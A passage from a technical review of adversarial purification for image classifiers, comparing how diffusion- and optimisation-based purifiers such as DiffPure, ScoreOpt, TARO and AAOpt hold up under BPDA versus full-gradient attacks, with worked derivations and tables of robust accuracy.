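The perturbation model is unnecessary for ordinary image damage. Across five kinds of corruption, TARO-2 averaged 89.1% accuracy, the hybrid 87.4% and AAOpt 87.1%. TARO-2 was strongest on Gaussian noise, where it raised accuracy from 45.6% to 92.0%. It lowered accuracy on brightness changes from 93.8% to 91.3%, which is unsurprising for a method that removes noise.

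### Running time

Five updates on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor took 1.05 seconds with AAOpt, 1.16 with ScoreOpt-O, 1.38 with TARO-2 and 1.45 with the two-level hybrid. Adding a second noise level to AAOpt therefore increases its running time by 38%. TARO avoids some computation by not differentiating through the denoiser.

The tested defence is considerably slower than the timed run. On CIFAR-10 it used 20 updates and 20 random samples, which is 80 times the work. If time grows in proportion to the work, TARO-2 would need about 110 seconds per batch, or 0.86 seconds per image.

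## How denoisers and restoration algorithms behave under attack

Purifiers rely on a denoiser to undo an attack, but the attacker chooses part of the denoiser's input. An attack can therefore also aim at the restoration itself. Let Rec be any method that turns a measurement into an image, and let y = Hx be the noiseless measurement of a clean image x. The worst-case noise e solves

maximise ‖Rec(y + e) − x‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η

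where η limits the length of e. This is the problem that PGD solves for classifiers, with the error of the restored image in place of the classifier's loss. In purification, H is the identity and e is δ. If the maximum is much larger than η, a small δ can make the purifier return an image that is further from the clean one than the attacked image was.

### Worst-case noise against networks and total variation

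By 2020, several groups had reported that tiny changes to a measurement could cause severe artefacts in images reconstructed by neural networks. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) asked whether classical methods do any better. They attacked total variation in the same way, by differentiating through its ADMM iterations. For images that suit total variation, theory guarantees that its error is at most a constant times η.

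One of their networks, ItNet, alternates gradient steps on the data term with a U-Net. It has the structure of plug-and-play but is trained for one specific H. The table gives average error as a percentage of the true signal's norm, and noise level as a percentage of the measurement's norm. The tasks were to recover stepwise signals of 256 values from 100 random sums, 784-pixel handwritten digits from 300 random sums, and images of ellipses from a sixth of their Fourier coefficients.

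| Task and noise level | Total variation, random noise | Total variation, worst case | ItNet, random noise | ItNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise signals, 6% | 9.74 | 17.21 | 5.33 | 16.42 |
| Digits, 10% | 34.20 | 50.85 | 7.32 | 18.06 |
| Ellipses, 8% | 5.52 | 20.72 | 2.50 | 18.98 |

For comparison, a CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of about 28, so a perturbation can be up to about 6% of that length under the usual ℓ∞ budget and about 2% under the ℓ2 budget.

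The network did at least as well as total variation under worst-case noise in all three tasks, even though total variation was tuned to each noise level. On real knee scans with 2.5% worst-case noise, ItNet's error was 9.20%, compared with 12.96% for total variation. Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between random and worst-case noise as comparable for both kinds of method. That is roughly true in percentage points, but not as a ratio. On the ellipses, worst-case noise multiplied total variation's error by 3.8 and ItNet's by 7.6. Good results under random noise are therefore an especially poor predictor of how a network will behave under attack.

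When Genzel and colleagues trained ItNet on noiseless measurements of the digits, its error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. Adding random noise to the training measurements prevented this. Denoisers and diffusion models always train on noisy images, so they should avoid this failure.

At the highest noise levels, the networks reconstructed ellipses that were not in the original picture. Total variation produced the same ellipses when Genzel and colleagues gave it the same altered measurements, so the ellipses came from real features that the attack had put into the measurements, not from a defect of the networks. Perturbations made for total variation did not transfer to the networks in this way. Blau and colleagues' attacks on a purifier and classifier together similarly changed the object's appearance.

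### Perturbations that transfer between denoisers

In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker may not need to know which denoiser a purifier uses. They took photographs with added Gaussian noise and used PGD to find a further small change that would maximize the error in DnCNN's output. The altered inputs looked the same, but DnCNN's outputs had false texture in flat areas. The same inputs also degraded the output of six other denoisers, including DPIR, a plug-and-play method, whereas adversarial examples for classifiers transfer much less reliably.

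SwinIR, a transformer with a very different design from DnCNN, fell from an average of 30.4 dB to 29.4 dB on twelve test images. The loss ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 dB across the images. A loss of 1 dB means about 26% more squared error, which is a real degradation but far from a complete failure.

The transformer result suggests that similar architectures are not the cause. Similar training images do not seem to be the cause either, because attacks transferred between a DnCNN trained on animals and one trained on landscapes. Ning and colleagues therefore suggest that the cause is the Gaussian noise used to train all these denoisers. In d dimensions, noise of level s nearly always has a length close to s√d, with a standard deviation of about s/√2, which is 1.4% of the length for a patch of 50 × 50 pixels. The training noise thus fills only a thin shell, which they call a typical set, and a small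 perturbation can move the noise off it. Consistent with this, the most harmful perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction as the noise already in the image, and those at 90 degrees or more to it did no harm.

This explanation is incomplete. A perturbation parallel to the existing noise makes the noise stronger, so a denoiser set for the original noise level would do worse anyway. The attack also worked on blind denoisers, which are designed for unknown noise levels and should handle slightly stronger noise.

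Ning and colleagues propose training on a wider range of noise, with more samples from the regions that ordinary Gaussian noise rarely reaches. They report that this makes denoisers more robust and slightly improves ordinary denoising, whereas adversarial training usually makes it worse. The method changes only the training noise, so it works with any network design.

Their attacker sees the noise before choosing the perturbation. Purifiers such as DiffPure and ScoreOpt draw fresh noise afterwards, so the attacker cannot align δ with it. On CIFAR-10, the length of noise at level 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.18. Even the longest δ that the ℓ∞ budget allows is almost at right angles to random noise. Adding it increases the noise's length by only 0.11, so the sum stays well inside the shell. If the typical-set explanation is right, fresh noise protects a purifier against this kind of attack.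 RED and plug-and-play in their original forms add no noise, so they lack this protection.

### How a perturbation grows over iterations

Restoration algorithms run the denoiser many times, and each run can enlarge the perturbation. Kobler, Effland and colleagues (2020), in *Total Deep Variation*, note that the robustness of a reconstruction depends largely on the local Lipschitz constant of the whole algorithm, meaning the most it can stretch a small change in its input. A limit on the denoiser gives a limit on the algorithm. Suppose that

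‖D(x) − D(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖

for all images x and z. With H equal to the identity and λσ² = 2, RED's fixed-point update is x ← (y + 2D(x))/3. Run it once from the clean image and once from the attacked one, and let d be the distance between the two estimates. Each round gives

d_new ≤ (‖δ‖ + 2L·d_old)/3

If L is below 1.5, the bound settles at ‖δ‖/(3 − 2L):

| Lipschitz constant L | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
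|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest final distance, as a multiple of ‖δ‖ | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.25 | 5 |

At L = 2 the bound keeps growing and reaches about 35 times ‖δ‖ after ten rounds. The data term slows the growth because each round mixes in the original inputs, which differ only by δ. If an algorithm applied only the denoiser, with a constant of 1.1, the difference could grow 6.7-fold in 20 rounds. A perturbation reaches these upper limits only if it lies along the most stretched direction in every round. Random noise is unlikely to do this, but an attacker would look for a perturbation that does.

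Kobler and colleagues move the image down the gradient of a learned penalty for a limited time. Their bound on how far two slightly different runs can drift apart grows exponentially with the running time and with the Lipschitz constant of the gradients. They learn the stopping time together with the penalty instead of running the algorithm until it converges.

Requiring L ≤ 1 everywhere would prevent amplification, but good denoisers cannot meet this requirement. In the earlier example of a pixel whose clean value is −1 or 1, with noise of level 0.5, the ideal denoiser has a slope of 4 around 0 and turns a change of 0.1 there into about 0.39. Near the clean value 1, it turns the same change into less than 0.001. The denoiser is therefore very stable near a natural image but unstable halfway between two. If two natural images differ only in a faint detail, a small δ may be enough to reach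 the halfway point.

### Changed data, noise and scanner models

The May 2026 stability benchmark by Denker and colleagues covers newer methods, including RED-diff. It measures what happens when the noise vanishes, when the training images differ from the test images, and when the model of the scanner or the noise is slightly wrong, but it does not include worst-case attacks.

The main task is to reconstruct slices of walnuts from simulated X-ray scans. WCRR is a learned penalty with about 10,000 parameters. LSR is the squared residual ‖x − D(x)‖² with a DRUNet of 4 million parameters as D. The diffusion models have about 80 million parameters. DiffPIR alternates denoising with a proximal step on the data term and then adds noise. PnP-Flow does much the same with a flow model, a close relative of diffusion models. The table gives PSNR in dB for scans from 128 angles. The methods train on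 walnuts except in the three columns that name other training images.

| Method | No noise | Trained on body scans | Trained on ellipses | Trained on faces | Wrong angles | Wrong noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 42.61 | – | – | – | 27.77 | 27.89 |
| WCRR | 45.54 | 29.66 | 29.04 | 29.01 | 29.33 | 29.50 |
| LSR | 45.76 | 29.48 | 26.53 | 30.16 | 31.47 | 32.03 |
| DiffPIR | 41.13 | 24.85 | 27.11 | 29.20 | 30.79 | 30.12 |
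| PnP-Flow | 45.37 | 25.51 | 26.33 | 26.65 | 31.90 | 32.31 |
| RED-diff | 38.12 | 25.08 | 26.07 | 27.93 | 27.17 | 27.47 |
| DPS | 27.10 | 21.63 | 25.50 | 24.58 | 27.16 | 26.82 |

With noiseless data from this many angles, a reconstruction should come very close to the true image. RED-diff stopped improving early, and DPS did not improve at all. At a noise level of 0.001, RED-diff's squared disagreement with the measurement was 4.3 times what the noise alone would cause. Denker and colleagues suspect this is because RED-diff and DPS take plain gradient steps on the data term, while DiffPIR and PnP-Flow use a proximal step.

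Unfamiliar training images hurt the large models most. PnP-Flow reached 33.11 dB after training on walnuts and lost between 6.5 and 7.6 dB with the other training sets. RED-diff did worse than total variation, which needs no training, with all three sets. WCRR always did better than total variation. Denker and colleagues attribute this to WCRR's small size. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in their training and how they use the network.

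They also conclude that generative models are more robust than learned penalties to errors in the scanner or noise model. In the table, this is true only of PnP-Flow. LSR beat DiffPIR in both tests, and RED-diff and DPS scored below total variation.

RED-diff was fairly steady when only the random noise changed. Over 40 draws of noise on scans from 16 angles, its PSNR had an average standard deviation of 0.16 dB, compared with 0.31 dB for LSR and 0.50 dB for DPS. This is weak evidence about worst-case noise, because random and worst-case noise had very different effects in the 2020 experiments.

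The methods also fail in different ways. DiffPIR, using a model trained on human faces, put a human face into a hole in a photograph of a cat. WCRR and LSR filled the hole with a smooth blur, which is easier to recognise as a failure.

### From image error to wrong labels

A stable reconstruction does not guarantee a correct label. Genzel and colleagues applied a digit classifier to the output of each of their reconstruction methods and searched for noise that would change the predicted label. For both network and total variation reconstructions, accuracy was almost perfect under small perturbations and then dropped to zero as they grew. The reconstructed example was still recognisable as a 9. The Lipschitz bound allows this because, with L = 1, the purified image may still contain a perturbation of norm δ, and a normally trained classifier is not robust to perturbations of that size.

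A large image error does not imply a wrong label, since an attack on the reconstruction may only produce false texture that the classifier ignores. SwinIR's 1 dB loss therefore does not measure how many labels would change. Measuring that requires an attack that targets the purifier and classifier together.

The benchmark's ranking may not carry over to purification, because Denker and colleagues treat agreement with the measurement as desirable. That is appropriate for a scanner, but in ScoreOpt, pulling the result towards the attacked image greatly reduced robust accuracy. RED-diff's loose fit to the data could therefore be an advantage for purification.

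The results on training images unlike the test images are more directly relevant, because a purifier that replaces unfamiliar content with something from its training set can change the label even without an attack. Tests of purifiers on CIFAR-10 would rarely reveal this, because the diffusion models usually train on the same kind of images.

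## Testing recovery against an attacker who knows the method

An attacker who knows the whole defence looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise L(f(P(x + δ)), label) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ budget

where P is the purifier, f the classifier and L the classifier's loss. A weak attack makes a purifier look more robust than it is. Most of the scores for purifiers come from attacks that approximate P in some way, and several have fallen sharply under more exact ones.

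### What the attack has to include

The attack has to target P and f together, because a perturbation made for f alone may not survive purification. Most purifiers draw fresh noise on every run, so the attack also has to handle gradients that vary from run to run. EOT does this by averaging the gradients of several runs. The random error in the average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging twenty runs makes it about 4.5 times smaller than in a single run.

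The attacker's gradient should pass through every step of the purifier P. BPDA skips this by treating P as the identity when computing the gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this assumes purification returns an image close to the clean one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Averaging filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, and BPDA works fairly well on them. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA's gradients do not match their behaviour.

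Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not make the classifier more robust. AutoAttack removes the need to tune an attack by hand, but it does not solve this problem because it relies mostly on the gradients it receives. *AMRM-Pure* cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences, and instead uses PGD with 200 steps, 20 runs per step and exact gradients.

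### Differentiating through the inner optimisation

Purifiers such as ScoreOpt, which reduces a denoising error, are themselves optimisation loops. They start from z₀ = x_adv and repeat

z ← z − η∇R(z)

where R is the purifier's objective and η its step size. An attacker needs to know how the final image z_T changes when x_adv changes. By the chain rule, this is a product with one factor per step:

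∂z_T/∂x_adv = (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)

Here H_k is the Hessian of R, its matrix of second derivatives, at the image z_k. If the attack treats ∇R as a constant, the Hessians become zero and every factor becomes the identity. The attack then computes the same gradient as BPDA, even if its designer intended to differentiate through everything. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that common software omits these second derivatives by default, so this mistake is easy to make, and averaging over more random runs does not correct it.

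The two-pixel denoiser from the RED example shows how much the Hessians can matter. Suppose that a purifier takes five steps of size 1 down its RED penalty. Each step halves the contrast between the pixels and preserves their average, so about 3% of the contrast remains. The attacker wants to raise the classifier's score, which rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second. An attacker who ignores the Hessians would raise the first pixel by ε and lower the second by ε. Purification removes nearly all of this change, and the score rises by only 0.05ε. The full gradient is about (0.27, 0.23). Both components are positive, so the attacker should raise both pixels by ε. Purification leaves that change intact, and the score rises by 0.5ε, about eleven times as much.

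Differentiating through only one of the five steps gives the gradient (0.63, −0.13). Its signs are still wrong, so this attack produces the same poor perturbation as BPDA.

TARO moves the image towards a target u(z) built from several denoised copies. With plain gradient steps, the factor changes slightly to (1 − η)I + ηJ, where J is the Jacobian of u. TARO can hold u constant within each step, but the attack's gradient must include J because u changes with the input. Without J, the factor is just (1 − η)I, so the attack only rescales the BPDA gradient.

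The memory needed to compute full gradients long discouraged their use. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, list the computation's depth, memory use and randomness as reasons even advanced attacks had failed against diffusion purifiers. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by saving only the image after each step and recomputing the rest when needed. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant, while ordinary differentiation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

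They used it on a 1,500-step purifier that Hill had helped to design. That purifier repeatedly moves the image down the gradient of a learned penalty and adds a little noise, so it resembles RED more closely than DiffPure does. The purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.80% under BPDA but only 6.08% under full gradients, so the BPDA test had greatly overstated its robustness.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a similar gap for a diffusion purifier. Accuracy was 69% on 100 images when the attack used a separate network to approximate the gradients. When the attack computed gradients through the entire defence, average accuracy was 28.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly, equivalent to about 20% accuracy on all images.

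### The falling score of DiffPure

DiffPure, the most heavily tested diffusion purifier, adds noise to the attacked image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In a 2023 re-evaluation, Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using gradients computed through a shortened version of the purification, and found that its accuracy was 30 points lower than under BPDA.

In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in earlier full-gradient attacks too. In some attacks, rounding made the network run at slightly different noise levels when the software recomputed its steps. Others averaged too few runs. Correcting the gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% in an earlier full-gradient test to 48.05%, although the corrected attack took only 10 steps.

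The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in different tests. The classifiers and test images vary somewhat.

| Source | Attack and scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by Zhang and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT, approximate gradients | 51.25% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 42.2% |
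| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradients, majority of 10 runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | The same attack, any failure in 10 runs | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD with EOT, full gradients, average of 50 runs | 41.76% |

Three groups that used full gradients measured robust accuracy between 39% and 42%, apart from the row that counts any failure. Their agreement makes about 40% a credible estimate, which is roughly half the BPDA score and well below the scores of the best adversarially trained networks. The length of the sampling process matters little. Li and colleagues tried two samplers with 10 and 100 steps, and robust accuracy stayed between 41% and 46%.

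The two rows from Kassis and colleagues differ only in the rule for scoring a random defence. If purification gives the right label for an attacked image 80% of the time, at least six of ten runs succeed with probability 0.97, and all ten succeed with probability 0.11. Kassis and colleagues argue for requiring all runs to succeed where attackers can resubmit an image, as they can to a spam filter. They recommend a majority vote when the defender can run purification several times.

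Scoring from one run is also unreliable. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, and single runs gave accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging 50 runs narrowed the range to 55–58%. Poor scoring can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Kang and colleagues reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under their attack, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they ran the attack's code and averaged 50 purifications per image. Du and colleagues warn that counting an image as lost the first time a random run fails exaggerates the attack's success.

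The purifier that Blau, Kawar, Elad and colleagues proposed in 2022 did somewhat worse than DiffPure in the same re-test. Du and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 76.47% under BPDA and 35.48% under full gradients. A purifier can also keep high clean accuracy on images unlike its training data while offering almost no protection. In the re-test, this purifier had 82.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, but only 7.65% robust accuracy. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, its robust accuracy was 37.89%.

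On ImageNet at 4/255, full gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier from the original 40.93% to 22%, though on only 100 images.

### Attacks that steer the diffusion model

The usual argument for diffusion purification is that its output must look like a natural image. With exact scores, the probability of an output is proportional to its density among natural images times a factor that falls with its distance from the input, so an unnatural output is extremely unlikely. Kassis and colleagues object that the scores come from a trained network, which an attacker can manipulate through its input. They prove that an attack with accurate gradients optimises the whole reverse process, and conclude that such an attack makes the diffusion model itself generate misleading images.

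Their theorem is weaker than this conclusion. It describes the network's parameters as depending on the input, although an attack changes only the image, not the parameters. The rest is essentially the chain rule, by which the attacker's gradient passes through the diffusion model, so the attack can influence every step. The theorem does not limit how far the output can move, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments. Nor does the attack strictly need errors in the network, because even an ideal denoiser amplifies small changes halfway between two natural images, where an attacker could push the result towards a natural image of the wrong class.

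Kassis and colleagues also tested an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It limits the LPIPS distance, a measure of visible difference, instead of the change to each pixel. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. This result fits the earlier calculations, since denoisers mostly preserve broad, smooth patterns because they are common in natural images.

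These figures are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack can make larger changes to individual pixels. Adversarial training did not help either, as accuracy was 0.78% with DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The attack therefore exposes a weakness that both kinds of defence share and that tests at the standard budgets do not measure.

### CLIPure and MimicDiffusion

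Two purifiers lost most of their reported robustness once the attack included second derivatives. One of them, MimicDiffusion, generates an image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the sampling. That guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives. The original evaluation left them out and reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues included them and measured 25.78% under a majority vote. Accuracy was 2.73% when any failure in 128 runs counted against the defence, but that rule would lower the score of almost any randomised defence.

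CLIPure works in the internal representation of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. One version optimises a similarity score and the other uses a diffusion objective, with reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. When Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the test with gradients through the inner loop, both accuracies fell to 0.0%.

A fall to zero cannot be due to sampling error or scoring, so the original gradients must have been almost useless. The corrected test comes from researchers with a competing method, so an independent repetition would be useful. Other work has used CLIPure as a strong baseline. *MANI-Pure* (2025), for example, gives it scores between 83% and 94% in a CIFAR-10 comparison and claims gains of two to three points over earlier methods for its own approach. Such gains mean little if the attacks in the comparison leave out the same derivatives.

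Wesego and Rooshenas argue that researchers must keep the inner loop intact when they evaluate test-time optimisation as a defence, but they do not conclude that it is useless. Their own main results for TARO do not meet this standard, because the PGD attack used to produce them approximates the gradient of 20 updates with a single step.

### Randomness instead of recovery

DiffPure keeps about 40% accuracy under attacks that use exact gradients, while an undefended classifier drops to zero. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes this remaining robustness to randomness, which helps diffusion purifiers avoid the most effective attack directions. According to the paper, they have little ability to remove a perturbation.

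The paper's test gives the attacker the random draws in advance, which turns the purifier into a fixed function. If purification removed δ, knowing the draws should make little difference. Hoang and colleagues quote DiffPure's accuracy in this test as 16.8% with a random sampler and 4.98% with a deterministic one. Most of the 40% therefore seems to depend on the attacker not knowing the noise.

This protection is real, because a defender can draw the noise after receiving the image, and no attacker can predict it. Randomised smoothing even uses random noise and a vote to provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The objection is to calling the result a recovery of the clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities* supports this objection with maps of how classifiers respond to small changes after purification. Purification mostly suppressed or redirected the effect of a perturbation and rarely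 restored the original response.

The published attack on PurSAMERE doesn't show whether it is a counterexample. PurSAMERE reached 69.08% accuracy against an attacker who knew its fixed noise, but that attack used BPDA rather than full gradients. The 1,500-step purifier tested by Du and colleagues lost nearly 44 points when full gradients replaced BPDA. PurSAMERE may hold up better because it searches for flat minima.

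### ScoreOpt, AAOpt and TARO

When Zhang and colleagues checked their approximate gradient against the exact one, they limited ScoreOpt to a single optimisation step, though it normally needs about five. With one step, the chain-rule product has only one factor, so an approximation that covers one step should do well. In the two-pixel example, the same approximation is exact for a one-step purifier but gives the wrong perturbation for a five-step one.

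Wesego and Rooshenas ran three additional tests on two methods they designed, TARO and AAOpt, the second of which adds a learned model of perturbations. One test checks whether TARO's robustness comes from holding its target fixed with a stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy under the ℓ∞ PGD attack fell from 88.27% to 86.51% for TARO-2 and from 88.57% to 87.13% for TARO-3. The two hybrids that combine TARO with AAOpt's perturbation model each lost just over one percentage point.

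They conclude that the gains do not come from broken gradients, but the test cannot establish this. It uses the same one-step approximation as the main results, so the attack never differentiates through all the updates, with or without the stop-gradient. Removing the stop-gradient also changes the purifier, because its updates then include the denoiser's Jacobian. The test does show that TARO works about equally well with and without the Jacobian term.

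Another test adapts the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues and uses 64 images in each of three trials. DiffPure and single-step denoising both scored 0.0%, while AAOpt reached 85.41% and the two-level hybrid 90.10%. The zeros show that the attack works on ordinary diffusion purifiers, but not that it works on an optimisation loop, where it needs different derivatives. Wesego and Rooshenas do not specify how they computed these derivatives. When they applied perturbations made for DiffPure to the other two methods, accuracy was 93.2% for AAOpt and 94.7% for the hybrid. The direct attack therefore lowered accuracy by only 5 to 8 points more than perturbations made for a different defence. The test did not include TARO on its own or ScoreOpt.

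The most informative test runs AutoAttack on 128 images, with EOT and gradients through the complete optimisation. An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.0 percentage points for p = 0.71 and n = 128. The table compares the results with those of the approximate PGD attack.

| Method | PGD, approximate gradients | AutoAttack, full gradients | Standard error of the AutoAttack result |
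|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% | 3.9 points |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% | 3.1 points |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% | 4.0 points |
| TARO-2 hybrid | 86.91% | 87.50% | 2.9 points |

TARO-2 lost 17 points, far more than sampling error can explain, so the approximate attack had clearly made TARO-2 look more robust than it is. It went from 23 points ahead of ScoreOpt-O to 3 points behind. That 3-point difference is four images and could easily be chance. There is therefore no good evidence that denoising at two noise levels makes TARO-2 more robust than ScoreOpt-O.

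The hybrid's 16-point lead over TARO-2 is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real for this attack. The perturbation model evidently makes a large difference, either by helping to remove δ or by making the gradients harder to use. But the hybrid leads AAOpt by fewer than three images, so adding a second noise level to AAOpt has no measurable benefit here.

A stronger attack should lower accuracy, but the other three methods scored as high as before or higher. Part of ScoreOpt-O's rise may come from different settings or test images. AAOpt and the hybrid may be truly robust, and the approximate attack may have already found nearly all their weaknesses. Another possibility is that the full-gradient attack failed to find good perturbations within its limited steps and runs.

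There is not yet enough independent evidence to choose between these explanations. No group other than Wesego and Rooshenas appears to have published a full-gradient test of AAOpt or TARO, and the 2026 re-test by Du and colleagues does not cover AAOpt, TARO or ScoreOpt.

Researchers can check whether an attack was strong enough by running it longer and seeing whether accuracy falls further. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages that AI agents read, using exact gradients through every run of the denoiser. It then continues the attack for more steps and adds a restart. This lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early.

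It also raises the budget to 128/255, enough to turn any image uniform grey. At that budget, accuracy should fall to chance, and anything higher indicates that the attack is missing perturbations that exist. The two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%, though on only 10 pages. Wesego and Rooshenas report neither check for AAOpt or TARO.
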